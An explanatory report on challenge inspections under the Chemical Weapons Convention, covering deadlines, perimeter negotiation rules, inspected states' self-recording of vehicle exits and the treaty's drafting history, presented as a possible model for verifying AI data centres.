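# Perimeter securing and exit monitoring in Chemical Weapons Convention challenge inspections, and how similar controls could work at AI facilities

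## What a challenge inspection is and how its clock runs

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a disarmament treaty that entered into force in 1997. Any member state can demand one at any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. International inspectors fly in, watch the vehicles that leave the site, take samples along its edge and then go inside. Nearly every step has a deadline, because chemicals, equipment and papers can be removed or destroyed during negotiations. These rules legally bind 193 states. No treaty in force gives international inspectors the right to watch the exits of a facility that trains AI models or to enter it, and any AI version of the chemical rules is so far a proposal or an analogy.

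### What the convention bans and how inspectors check it

The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires their destruction. The OPCW is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Its Technical Secretariat employs about 100 inspectors, according to Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not parties to the treaty.

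Whether a substance is a chemical weapon depends mostly on what its owner intends to do with it. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Munitions and equipment designed to release such chemicals count as weapons too. Drug makers use chlorine widely, for example, but it was also used in most of the chemical attacks in Syria's civil war (Greengarden, 2020, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). An inspector who finds chlorine therefore still has to work out what it is for.

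Routine inspections check what member states have declared. The treaty sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and each state declares the plants that make them above set amounts. The threshold is 100 grams a year for the most dangerous list and 30 tonnes a year for the list of chemicals with large commercial uses. The weakness, as Bertha notes, is that a chemical missing from the schedules is also missing from the declarations. The Novichok nerve agents were always illegal as weapons, but no state had to declare them until June 2020, when an amendment adopted in response to the 2018 poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Britain took effect.

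A challenge inspection starts when one member state accuses another of not complying with the convention. It can go to any facility or location under the accused state's jurisdiction or control, declared or not, and its only purpose is to settle whether that state has complied. The convention also provides for investigations of alleged use, which a state can request when it believes that someone has used chemical weapons against it or threatens to.

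### Who does what

Article IX, which governs challenge inspections, urges member states to discuss their concerns before requesting an inspection. A state with doubts about another's compliance can ask it for clarification, either directly or through the Executive Council, the smaller of the OPCW's two governing bodies of member states. The other state has ten days to answer. A state can also skip this step and request a challenge inspection immediately.

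The requesting state sends its request to the Executive Council and, at the same time, to the Director-General, who heads the Technical Secretariat. The request must specify the inspected state, the point of entry (the airport or port where the inspectors will arrive), the size and type of the site, the suspected violation with the information behind it, and the observer the requesting state wants to send. The requesting state can withhold the exact location until just before the Director-General has to pass it on, so an inspected state with a seat on the Council could learn that an inspection is coming before it learns where.

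The Director-General must acknowledge the request within an hour and has little discretion after that. He or she checks that the request is complete, helps the requesting state correct it if it is not, and picks a team from a list of specially designated inspectors, excluding nationals of the requesting and inspected states.

Only the Executive Council can stop the process, and only if three quarters of all its members vote to do so within 12 hours of receiving the request. They must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. The requesting and inspected states don't take part in the decision. Because the threshold counts all members, an abstention helps the inspection go ahead, as does the Council's failure to act in time. If the convention instead required a majority in favour of each inspection, the inspected state's allies could protect it by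 staying away from the vote.

The inspected state must transport the team, assist it and give it access. It has the duty and the right to demonstrate its compliance, and the right matters to an innocent state that wants to clear its name. It may refuse the observer, but the refusal goes into the final report. An accepted observer can stay in touch with their embassy and make recommendations, which the inspectors may follow or ignore. The inspected state decides what the observer can see inside the site.

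The inspectors' report sets out facts and assesses how much access and cooperation they received. The Executive Council, rather than the inspectors, then considers whether a violation occurred and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If the request was abusive, the Council can consider whether the requesting state should bear some of the cost.

### The time limits

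Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex sets the timetable, and is available on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Most of the time limits run from when the inspectors arrive at the point of entry, which is hour 0 in the table.

| Step | Undeclared site | Declared facility |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council can stop the inspection | Within 12 hours of receiving the request | Same |
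| Director-General names the site to the inspected state | At least 12 hours before the planned arrival | Same |
| Inspectors arrive at the point of entry | Hour 0 | Hour 0 |
| Inspected state starts self-monitoring, its own record of vehicle exits | By hour 12 | By hour 12 |
| Perimeter talks at the point of entry end | By hour 24 | No talks needed if the declared boundary encloses the requested one |
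| Inspectors reach the perimeter | By hour 36 | By hour 24 |
| Inspected state's alternative perimeter becomes final if talks fail | 72 hours after the inspectors reach the location | No talks needed if the declared boundary encloses the requested one |
| Inspectors get access | By hour 108 | After at most 3 hours of briefing and planning at the final perimeter; within 12 hours at declared weapons-development sites |
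| Inspection ends | After 84 hours at most, unless the inspected state agrees to more | Same |
| Preliminary report goes to the Director-General | Within 72 hours of the team's return to base | Same |
| Inspected state receives the draft final report | Within 20 days of the inspection's end | Same |

Suppose the inspectors land at 8 a.m. on a Monday and every step at an undeclared site takes as long as the treaty permits. The inspected state learned the location by 8 p.m. on Sunday. It must start recording vehicle exits by 8 p.m. on Monday. Talks at the airport about the site's boundary must stop by 8 a.m. on Tuesday, and the inspectors must be at a perimeter by 8 p.m. that day. From then on they can watch the exits and take samples outside the boundary, even if the two sides still disagree about where it should run. They enter at 8 p.m. on Friday. Their 84 hours inside end at 8 a.m. the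 following Tuesday, eight days after they landed.

The 108-hour limit allows up to 36 hours to reach the site and up to 72 more to negotiate its boundary. A cooperative state can let inspectors in much sooner, but a state with something to hide has little reason to. If the Director-General gives the minimum notice, such a state can have 120 hours between learning the location and admitting inspectors. Bertha describes challenge inspections as an "any time, any place" concept. The "any place" part is largely accurate, but five days, though short by diplomatic standards, is long enough to remove material by truck. Perimeter monitoring is meant to make such removal harder.

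Declared facilities avoid most of this delay because the OPCW already has a boundary on file, which leaves less to dispute. Inspectors can be inside an ordinary declared facility by about hour 27. However, the treaty defines "declared facility" narrowly. Many plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals appear in national declarations but fall outside the definition, so the 36-hour limit for reaching the perimeter still applies to them.

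### Managed access

Under what the treaty calls managed access, the inspectors and the inspected state negotiate what the team may see and do in each part of the site, so that the state can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The state may remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment, log off computers, or limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all.

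The inspected state must allow the greatest degree of access it can, subject to its constitutional rules on property and searches. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way, for example by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use managed access to hide a violation. Inspectors cannot tell from a shroud whether it covers a legitimate secret or an illegal one, so they also report how far the restrictions kept them from doing their job.

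### A right that no state has used

No state had requested a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use by July 2025, when the OPCW's Director-General issued the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested an inspection. In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three suspected chemical weapons sites. Greengarden argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, especially because OPCW inspectors had twice visited one of the three sites, the Barzah research centre, and reported no sign of a violation.

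In the latest case, European governments accused Russia of poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with the toxin epibatidine. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* still described the inspection mechanism as never used. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants a tougher line, complained in February that governments had gone no further than statements, diplomatic snubs and requests for clarification. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom made a formal clarification request under Article IX in March, that Russia answered eight days later, and that France followed up in May. The treaty recommends seeking clarification this way before a challenge inspection.

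No state has requested a challenge inspection, partly because states have found substitutes. The OPCW lists ad hoc missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom, all at the request of member states or on the decision of its governing bodies. States also fear that an inspection would find nothing, which would in effect help the accused. Meduza reports that Marc-Michael Blum thinks an ordinary laboratory probably made the epibatidine and that its staff could easily remove the traces before inspectors arrived. Bertha warns that expectations and media attention grow with every year that passes without an inspection, which would make an inconclusive first attempt more damaging. The Secretariat has no power to open an investigation itself, as the Director-General reminded the Council in a statement that the OPCW (2025) issued that October.

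The Secretariat says it could respond if a request came. It ran a workshop on challenge inspections and alleged-use investigations for 16 people in December 2024, and in May 2025 it put 13 inspectors through complex scenarios with live chemical agents in Slovakia. Member states are less prepared. By the end of May 2025, according to the OPCW, 51 states had not designated a point of entry and 20 had given no usable answer about visas for inspectors. Fewer than half had arranged standing or expedited clearance for the unscheduled flights a team might need. A team waiting for a visa or a flight permit has not reached hour 0, so if the Director-General has already named the site, the delay gives the inspected state extra time.

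In November 2026 the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that the organisation was missing a quarter of its annual budget. She did not name the United States, but the shortfall comes largely from missing American payments, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The Russian state news agency TASS reported in *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) that she asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December. It is unclear whether a team could still leave at a few hours' notice during such a pause.

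### What an AI data centre contains

An AI data centre is a large building full of computers, with a very large power supply. The computers train and run AI models on accelerators, which are chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), designed for the huge number of multiplications this requires. A server, which is a single computer in a metal case, holds several accelerators, often eight, and servers are stacked in racks, which are steel cabinets roughly as tall as a person. The biggest sites hold hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Separate storage machines keep the training data and saved copies of models on solid-state or magnetic drives. Fibre-optic links connect the racks so that thousands of accelerators can work on one model together, and other fibres connect the building to the internet or to the operator's other sites. A model is a set of files containing its weights. These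 are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone who has the weights, suitable software and enough accelerators can run the model somewhere else, and copying the weights leaves the original in place.

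## Requested, alternative and final perimeters

Inspectors can only watch a site's exits once they know where the site ends, and the requesting and inspected states may disagree about that. Part X of the Verification Annex therefore provides for three boundaries. The requesting state draws the requested perimeter. An inspected state that cannot accept it must propose an alternative perimeter that contains all the ground inside the requested one. The final perimeter is whatever the inspectors and the inspected state agree on, or the alternative perimeter if they fail to agree.

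The choice of perimeter matters most in the days before the inspectors go inside. Until then they work in the perimeter band, a strip up to 50 metres wide just outside the perimeter, so a perimeter further out keeps them further from the buildings. A larger perimeter also leaves them more ground to search in their 84 hours inside.

### How the requesting state draws its line

The requesting state must identify the site as specifically as it can. Under Part X, as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces it, this means a site diagram tied to a reference point, with geographic coordinates to the nearest second if possible. A second of latitude is about 31 metres on the ground. If it can, the requesting state also sends a map showing roughly where the site lies and a diagram showing the requested perimeter as precisely as possible. The line itself has to follow three rules:

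- It must run at least 10 metres outside any building or other structure.
- It must not cut through an existing security enclosure, such as a fenced compound.
- If the requesting state wants to include a security enclosure, the line must run at least 10 metres outside it.

If a laboratory has a fence 30 metres from its walls, the requesting state can draw the perimeter inside the fence, at least 10 metres from the walls, or at least 10 metres outside the fence. It cannot include the laboratory and a loading yard across the road while leaving out the rest of the fenced compound, because the perimeter would cross the fence.

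If the requested perimeter breaks these rules, the inspection team redraws it to conform. A drawing mistake therefore doesn't give the inspected state a reason to turn the team away. The team can redraw the perimeter only to meet these rules, so it cannot shrink one merely because the site looks too big.

The 10-metre distances are minimums, and the rules for drawing a perimeter set no maximum size. A requesting state that suspects a factory complex but doesn't know which building matters can draw the perimeter around the whole complex. The drawback is that the inspectors then have to find the right building.

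### The tests for an alternative perimeter

The inspected state cannot use an alternative perimeter to remove a building from the inspection, because the new line must include the whole of the requested perimeter. The new line should also stay close to the old one, allowing for natural terrain and man-made boundaries, and should normally run near the surrounding security barrier if the site has one. To show that the two lines are close, the inspected state should meet at least two of three criteria:

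- **Area:** the alternative perimeter does not take in a significantly greater area than the requested perimeter.
- **Distance:** it lies a short, uniform distance from the requested perimeter.
- **Visibility:** at least part of the requested perimeter is visible from it.

Part X gives no figures for "significantly greater" or "short". The visibility criterion is easy to meet, since a view of one corner from one spot would satisfy it.

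The inspected state "shall" include the whole requested perimeter, but it "should" meet the closeness criteria. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), a report on a Washington workshop of 28 experts from eight countries, distinguishes between the same two words in Article IX, where "shall" is legally binding and "should" is not. If the same reading applies to Part X, a state that proposes an oversized perimeter has disregarded guidance but hasn't broken a rule.

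Part X also doesn't assign anyone to decide whether an alternative perimeter meets the criteria. The inspectors can refuse it, but if they keep refusing, it becomes final anyway.

### From the airport to the default

Talks on the perimeter start at the point of entry. If the inspected state accepts the requested perimeter, it must become final within 24 hours of the team's arrival. No talks are needed at a facility whose declared boundary encloses the requested perimeter, though the inspected state may agree to shrink the declared boundary to match the request.

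An inspected state that rejects the requested perimeter must propose an alternative as soon as possible, and by hour 24 at the latest. The team can accept the alternative, which then becomes the final perimeter, or negotiate. Negotiations at the airport must also end by hour 24. If the team still has not accepted the alternative perimeter, the inspected state must take it to a location there by hour 36.

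The 12 hours between these deadlines are for travel. If the site is remote, the inspected state can start the journey as early as hour 12. On arrival, the inspectors can use approved location-finding equipment and compare landmarks with their maps to check that they are at the right place. The inspected state has to help them.

The inspected state must also give the inspectors prompt access to the alternative perimeter, so that both sides can continue their talks at the site about the boundary and what the inspectors may see inside it. Exit monitoring and sampling go ahead in the meantime. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reached the location, the alternative perimeter becomes final.

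If the team arrives at the last permitted moment, hour 36, this default takes effect 72 hours later, at hour 108, which is also the deadline for entry. A dispute over the boundary can therefore last until that deadline but cannot delay it.

However, the 72 hours run from the inspectors' arrival at the location, while the 108 hours run from their arrival at the point of entry. If they reach the location 20 hours after arriving at the point of entry, the alternative perimeter becomes final at hour 92, and the inspected state has up to 16 more hours to let them in. If the state misses the travel deadline and delivers them at hour 40, the alternative perimeter does not become final until hour 112, but the state must still let them in by hour 108.

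Inspectors have a right of access to the area inside the requested perimeter and, if the final perimeter is different, to the area inside that too. Even if the inspected state gets the perimeter it proposed, it still has to admit inspectors to the area the requesting state named. How much they see in each building depends on managed access.

### A worked example

Suppose the requested perimeter is a square with 1-kilometre sides. If the inspected state moves every side out by 50 metres, the sides grow to 1.1 kilometres and the area grows by 21%, to 1.21 square kilometres. If it moves them out by 200 metres, the sides grow to 1.4 kilometres and the area grows by 96%, to 1.96 square kilometres. Moving the boundary of a square with sides of length *s* out by a distance *d* multiplies its area by ((*s* + 2*d*) / *s*)².

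The inspected state could also move only one side. The table compares the three cases.

| | 50 m on every side | 200 m on every side | 200 m on the north side only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosed area | 1.21 km² | 1.96 km² | 1.20 km² |
| Extra area | 21% | 96% | 20% |
| Length of boundary | 4.4 km | 5.6 km | 4.4 km |
| Area criterion | Probably met | Not met | Probably met |
| Distance criterion | Met | Uniform, but "short" is open to dispute | Not met, because the distance is not uniform |
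| Visibility criterion | Met on open ground | Met on open ground, but woods or hills could block the view | Met, because the two lines coincide on the other sides |

The inspectors would have little reason to object to the 50-metre proposal, but it would put them at some disadvantage. The band in which they can work before entry would start 50 metres further out, and the strip they could have used under the requested perimeter would become part of the site.

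The 200-metre proposal nearly doubles the area, so it must meet both of the other criteria. The outcome depends on whether 200 metres counts as a "short" distance. The inspectors could argue that it does not, because it is a fifth of the site's width. The inspected state would have a better case if a security fence already ran along the 200-metre line, since an alternative perimeter should normally follow such a barrier.

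Moving only the north side is a smaller change and would probably meet the criteria, but if the sensitive building stands by the north fence, it keeps the inspectors as far from the building as the 200-metre proposal does. The criteria limit how much a state can extend the perimeter overall better than they limit where it can extend it.

The limit on area also constrains large sites less than small ones. At a square site 200 metres across, moving each side out by 50 metres increases the area by 125%. At a square site 5 kilometres across, moving each side out by 200 metres adds only 17%. The owner of a large site can therefore push inspectors a long way back and still claim that the area is not significantly greater.

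### Why a state may want a larger boundary

An inspected state may want to keep inspectors away from sensitive buildings while they work outside the boundary. For example, a weapons laboratory that has nothing to do with chemicals may stand just inside the requested perimeter, where inspectors in the band outside it could photograph deliveries. Moving the perimeter outward protects the laboratory until managed access begins. The reason for moving it can be innocent, and Part X does not require the inspected state to give one.

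The other motive Tucker describes is to "dilute" the area the inspectors have to search. Suppose a guilty state wants to move drums from the suspect laboratory to a warehouse 150 metres outside the requested perimeter. If the requested perimeter becomes final, the truck has to pass the inspectors at a gate. If the state has moved the boundary out by 200 metres, the warehouse is inside it and the truck can get there without passing them. The drums are still on the site, but the inspectors have to find them in a larger area. If they spread their 84 hours evenly, they would have 84 hours per square kilometre inside the requested perimeter and about 43 inside the enlarged one.

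Good intelligence reduces the problem, because inspectors who know which building to visit don't need to search every part of the site equally. The workshop report compares inspecting a site too big to survey properly, without such intelligence, to looking for a needle in a haystack.

An alternative perimeter could be far larger than the requested one and still become final. Suppose the requesting state draws its perimeter around a compound 200 metres square in the middle of a military base 3 kilometres square, and the inspected state proposes the base's outer fence instead. The fence contains the whole requested perimeter and is a security barrier, but it encloses 225 times the area, lies more than a kilometre away and may offer no view of the compound. It therefore falls far short of the closeness criteria. If the inspectors reject it and the talks fail, Part X still makes it the final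 perimeter by default, unless the criteria are read as conditions for that default, which the text does not state. The requesting state is still protected by the separate right of access to the compound by hour 108.

Enlarging the perimeter also has a drawback for the inspected state. The workshop's organisers prepared a model mandate, the document in which the OPCW's Director-General instructs the inspection team. It authorises the team to inspect anywhere inside the final perimeter, even places the requesting state did not include. A state that encloses a neighbouring missile workshop to widen the search therefore gives inspectors a claim to enter it. The state can use managed access there, but it has to negotiate over a building that would otherwise have stayed out of the inspection. Forest and farmland are safer to enclose, though they offer fewer places to hide bulky equipment.

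### Why inspectors may accept it

Inspectors have to weigh the risk of accepting a poor perimeter against the time lost negotiating a better one. While they negotiate at the airport, they depend on the inspected state's own record of what is leaving the site. If they accept an alternative perimeter early, they can leave for the site and start monitoring the exits themselves sooner.

Inspectors gain a limited benefit from accepting the alternative perimeter early. The inspected state has to bring them there by hour 36 even if they reject it, and they can start exit monitoring as soon as they arrive. After that, continuing the dispute takes effort and uses up goodwill but doesn't reduce their monitoring time. They therefore have the most reason to concede when the journey is short and the inspected state is willing to leave for the site as soon as they agree.

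Accepting a larger perimeter does not guarantee inspectors earlier entry either. According to the workshop report, the US Department of Defense considered the full 108 hours an absolute right of the inspected state. Others disputed this view, and it is hard to reconcile with Part X, which requires access "as soon as possible". Still, an honest state may need days to work out who owns the site, find a usable map and secure its secrets.

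The model mandate tries to tell the team when to give way. It lets the team accept an alternative or negotiate a compromise under these conditions:

- The requested perimeter breaks the drawing rules.
- The alternative perimeter meets the closeness criteria and does not hinder the inspection.
- The change makes exit monitoring substantially easier.
- The team can still carry out an effective inspection with the resources it has.

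The mandate joins these conditions with "and", so read literally, it would let the team accept an alternative only when the requesting state had drawn its own line wrongly. That is very unlikely to be the intention. In the workshop's fictional scenario, OPCW headquarters told the team within an hour to accept the proposed line with one change. The last two conditions are the most useful in practice. A boundary that follows a fence with two gates may be much easier to watch than a smaller one that crosses open fields, even if it adds some ground to search.

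### Coarse maps and scattered sites

Some boundary disputes arise because the map doesn't show enough detail. In Tucker's example, the two sides argue over which side of a road the requested perimeter follows, because a faxed map is too coarse to show it. On a 1:50,000 map, a pen line half a millimetre wide covers 25 metres, which is wider than most roads and more than twice the 10-metre distance that the drawing rules require. Coordinates given to the nearest second are no more precise than that line.

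The workshop report treats settling such questions as clarifying the requested perimeter, not proposing an alternative. This distinction helps the inspectors because if they and their hosts agree that the line runs along the north side of the road, the requested perimeter has not changed and the inspectors have conceded nothing. A state that wants to cause delay has an incentive to present the same question as a disagreement over the boundary. A requesting state can prevent much of this by sending a large-scale diagram with its request.

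Sites in several separate parts are also difficult, because the requesting state must, according to the workshop report, draw the requested perimeter as one continuous line even when the areas of concern do not adjoin. Suppose a company makes a chemical in one compound and stores it in another, each 300 metres square, with a kilometre of other people's land between them. The compounds cover 0.18 square kilometres together. A rectangle around both covers 0.48 square kilometres, almost two-thirds of which is land of no interest to the requesting state. A data-centre campus spread over several plots would have the same problem.

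The requesting state could join the compounds with a narrow corridor, since Part X doesn't prescribe a shape. But a road for trucks between the compounds might leave the corridor and re-enter it, and each crossing would be another exit to watch. A broad boundary keeps internal traffic inside but, like any enlarged perimeter, also lets the suspect material move around within it. Neighbours inside the boundary would also face an inspection because of where their land lies.

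### How the alternative perimeter entered the treaty

The alternative perimeter came late in the negotiations at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. In February 1984, the United Kingdom's *Verification and Compliance* argued that routine inspections of declared plants would not necessarily reveal every suspected violation, so a challenge procedure was also needed. The United States went further that year with a draft treaty that provided for challenge inspections anywhere and at any time, at short notice and with no right of refusal.

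The Soviet Union and its allies rejected this because, according to Bernauer (1990) in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, they wanted the state facing an inspection to make the final decision on whether inspectors could enter a facility. The American draft also proposed a panel of five states, including the two superpowers, that would decide whether an inspection could go ahead. Most delegations in every political group opposed the panel, many because they considered it discriminatory.

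In 1986, Britain suggested a compromise in which the inspected state could offer alternatives to full access when such access would endanger national security. The United States did not support the idea and proposed managed access instead. In 1987, the Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections at all facilities, which put it closer to the American position than to the British one.

The strongest remaining doubts were among other states. Bernauer names Argentina, Brazil, India, Yugoslavia and China as reluctant, partly because a challenge implies an accusation. They had not explained their reasons in detail, but he suggests they may have feared for their industries or military sites, or worried about a hostile neighbour.

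By the end of 1989 the delegations broadly accepted that an inspected state could propose alternatives in exceptional cases. The examples that Bernauer gives include partial access, observation from outside and taking samples around the site. A different boundary is not among them. What divided the delegations was what should happen if the two sides could not agree on an alternative within 24 hours:

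- Western and Soviet-bloc countries mainly wanted the inspection to go ahead with full access, as the requesting state had asked.
- China and India seemed to lean towards letting the inspection team decide.
- Some non-aligned countries wanted to refer the matter to the Executive Council, which critics feared would delay the inspection or decide on political grounds.

A year later, Cooper (1990), who was then advising the British delegation, wrote in *Inspections on Request* that the scope of these inspections was still a particular difficulty in the negotiations. He recalled that negotiators had first imagined challenge inspections as dramatic measures of last resort.

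The alternative perimeter most likely entered the draft convention in 1991. Hansard (1991) records a British minister telling Parliament that the United States had submitted new proposals for a challenge inspection regime on 15 July, co-sponsored by Britain, Australia and Japan. In October the chairman of the chemical weapons committee set out the results of his consultations in the Conference on Disarmament's *Article 9, Procedure for challenge inspections* (1991), as a basis for further drafting. American influence on the wider draft remained strong, and *Arms Control* (1991), by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the whole convention back to the 1984 US proposal.

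The perimeter rules were complete by 22 June 1992, when the committee's chairman circulated the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992). The draft contains the 10-metre distances, the two-out-of-three criteria, the 72-hour default and the 108-hour deadline for access, in almost the same words as the treaty that states signed in January 1993.

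This text divides the final say between the two states in a way that none of the 1989 positions did. If the talks fail, the inspected state's proposed boundary is adopted. But that state must still open the area named in the request, so the requesting state has the final say on entry. The negotiators left the extent of access inside to managed access, where each side can resist the other's demands.

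States that wanted more protection also gained time. In 1989 delegations discussed getting inspectors to the site within 12 or 48 hours of the request. The 1992 draft gives the inspected state up to 36 hours after the inspectors land to get them there. The 1989 working papers would also have let inspectors search any vehicle entering or leaving the site. The 1992 draft exempts all vehicles entering the site and personal passenger cars leaving it.

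## The inspected state's duty to record vehicle exits before inspectors arrive

Inspectors may take a day and a half to get from the airport to an undeclared site, and vehicles can leave the site during that time. Part X therefore requires the inspected state to record vehicle exits itself and give the record to the inspectors when they arrive. This arrangement has two weaknesses. Recording can start a full day after the state learns which site will be inspected, and the state under suspicion keeps the record.

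### What the state has to record

Under paragraph 23 of Part X, in the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the inspected state must start recording vehicle exits no later than 12 hours after the inspection team arrives at the point of entry. The record must cover all land, air and water vehicles at every exit of the requested perimeter, so a chemical works with two road gates, a rail siding, a helicopter pad and a jetty has five exits to cover. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* points out that the annexes have the same legal status as the treaty's main articles, so this duty is equally binding.

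The state has to record employees' private cars too, even though inspectors have no right to search them later. It doesn't have to record vehicles coming in or people leaving on foot.

Under paragraph 24, the record can consist of traffic logs, photographs, video or data from chemical detection equipment that the inspectors supply. Any one of these is enough, so a handwritten log meets the requirement. The paragraph doesn't specify what a log entry must contain. An entry such as "14:20, north gate, white truck" is factual information about an exit, but it omits the registration number, load and destination. The model mandate in Tucker addresses this gap by instructing the team to request cargo manifests for all departing military and commercial vehicles, aircraft and vessels, but Part X doesn't oblige the state to supply them.

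The state may instead choose to let one or more inspectors go to the site early and keep the record themselves. The inspectors can write logs, take photographs, film the traffic, use their own detection equipment and do anything else the two sides agree on.

The 12-hour allowance has a practical reason. The requesting state may not have sent a diagram of the perimeter in advance, and according to Tucker, the team hands over the requested perimeter with its mandate after landing. Officials may then have to work out where the perimeter crosses roads, send people there and find cameras. But they can start a log at the main gate without knowing the exact perimeter, so this difficulty better explains an incomplete early record than a missing one.

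### Handing over the record

The state must give inspectors its record of vehicle exits when they reach the alternative or final perimeter, whichever comes first. This is too late for the perimeter talks at the airport, so the inspectors may have to negotiate without knowing which exits are busy.

The change of boundary can also leave a gap in monitoring, because the state records exits from the requested perimeter but the inspectors may take over at an alternative perimeter further out. Suppose a truck carries drums from the suspect laboratory to a warehouse between the two perimeters. The trip should appear in the state's record if it happens at hour 20, but at hour 40 the inspectors at the outer gates won't see it. Part X doesn't specify whether the state must still be recording at the inner perimeter by then, so the team would do well to ask it to continue.

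Inspectors also can't reach every gate of a large site at once. In the workshop's fictional scenario, the hosts drive them to the gates and collect the logs and videotapes as they drop off each group. Recording has to continue at each gate until its inspectors arrive, or a truck could leave unrecorded during the handover.

### How long the site goes unwatched

Under the treaty's time limits, the state can learn the location 12 hours before the inspectors land and start recording vehicle exits as late as 12 hours after they land. Nobody has to record them during those 24 hours. If the inspectors then reach an undeclared site 36 hours after landing, the state will have monitored the exits itself for another 24 hours, and the inspectors will start watching 48 hours after the state learned the location.

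The table compares this with a declared facility and with a state that sends some inspectors straight to the gates, assuming a five-hour journey.

| | Undeclared site, at the limits | Declared facility, at the limits | Inspectors at the gates 5 hours after landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No required record | 24 hours | 24 hours | 17 hours |
| Only the state's own record | 24 hours | 12 hours | None |
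| Total before inspectors watch the exits | 48 hours | 36 hours | 17 hours |

The site can go more than 24 hours without a record. The state can wait until 12 hours after the team lands to start recording, so if it learns the location *N* hours before the landing, the gap can last *N* + 12 hours. The state must get at least 12 hours' notice before the team's *planned* arrival, but it may get more, and the team may land late. If the state gets the minimum notice and the team lands six hours late, the gap can last 30 hours.

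Tucker notes that a state violating the convention already knows where the violation is, so it may start hiding evidence as soon as it hears of a request. In the workshop's scenario, the deadline for starting self-monitoring comes about 45 hours after the request is delivered.

If a site can load one truck every two hours, 12 loads can leave in the 24 hours without a record. That is more than enough to remove papers, samples and a modest stock of chemicals. Production equipment is harder to remove because workers have to disconnect it and clean up afterwards. A satellite or a witness may see some of the traffic, but the state has no duty to help anyone reconstruct it.

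### Recording a departure doesn't prevent it

Paragraph 23 does not forbid vehicles from leaving. The state could let a loaded truck out at hour 13, record the exit truthfully and still comply with the paragraph. If the truck was carrying chemical weapons, the state would already have been violating the convention's ban on possessing them before the truck left.

The inspectors could ask where the truck went, but they might be unable to follow it. Their right of access ends at the perimeter, so if the truck drove to a depot 100 kilometres away, they would need the state's consent to go there, or a member state would have to request another challenge inspection. The inspectors can therefore learn from an accurate record that something left, but still be unable to find out what it was.

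A challenge inspection can also take place at a naval base or on a warship. Under an instruction from the US Department of the Navy (2018), ships and aircraft will not normally have to stay past their scheduled departure solely to accommodate an inspection, but commanding officers must coordinate any departure with their chain of command. The instruction is consistent with a duty only to record exits, though its wording does not protect an unscheduled departure made after the notification.

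A ban on departures would close the gap, but it would be very disruptive. A large chemical works may send out trucks all day, and a busy port can't easily stop its ships. If every challenge halted the site's traffic, a state could disrupt a rival's factory or naval base for two days just by making an accusation. The treaty's negotiators limited even the inspectors' own exit monitoring, which may not unreasonably hamper or delay the facility's normal operation.

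### Whether anyone should believe the record

Tucker reports that the OPCW considered self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility". This evidence is second-hand and dates from 2002. The workshop's discussions were not for attribution, and the report cites no official or document for the judgement. The distrust is still understandable, because the guards, cameras and logbook all belong to the inspected state, and a guard can leave a truck out of the log without forging anything.

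One argument for self-monitoring is that inspectors can check the log against other records. To hide a truck, the site would have to keep it out of the gate passes, weighbridge tickets and invoices as well as the log, and the driver and guards would have to keep quiet. British officials who had run trial inspections advised inspectors to use audit trails and to seek corroboration for whatever the inspected state tells them. Production records, overtime sheets and purchase orders can also help. If the log shows 11 trucks on a night when the weighbridge printed 12 tickets, the inspectors know which shift to question. Satellite images can provide a check from outside the site.

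The record also commits the state to an account of which vehicles left and when. Once it has handed over a log showing no departures on Tuesday night, it can't easily explain an empty storeroom by claiming that a routine delivery left then.

These checks are limited because the inspected state also controls most of the other records and can restrict access to them under managed access. The inspectors have 84 hours for the whole site, and according to Tucker, the OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing, who might recover a deleted gate record. Agreement between the log and the site's other paperwork is therefore weak evidence of innocence. A mismatch is more informative, although it could also result from a guard's miscount.

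The state's conduct is also evidence. Tucker suggests that a state that wanted to appear highly cooperative would let members of an advance team take positions on the requested perimeter right away. The inspectors' report covers cooperation, so the Executive Council would learn of this. It would also learn if a state started its log at the last minute and supplied only half a page.

But early cooperation is only modest evidence of innocence. A guilty state can welcome inspectors to the gates at no risk if it emptied the site before they landed, while an innocent state may move slowly because a private owner objects. A full video record that begins as soon as the state learns which site will be inspected is more reassuring, because a guilty state would then have to move its material in front of the cameras or tamper with them.

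The OPCW's reported verdict seems right for a handwritten log with no supporting evidence, but it is too harsh for continuous video of every exit that matches independent evidence.

### Who may stand at a private site's gate

The treaty requires the inspected state to record vehicle exits, but a company may own the gate. National law therefore determines who can keep the record there and what happens if the company objects.

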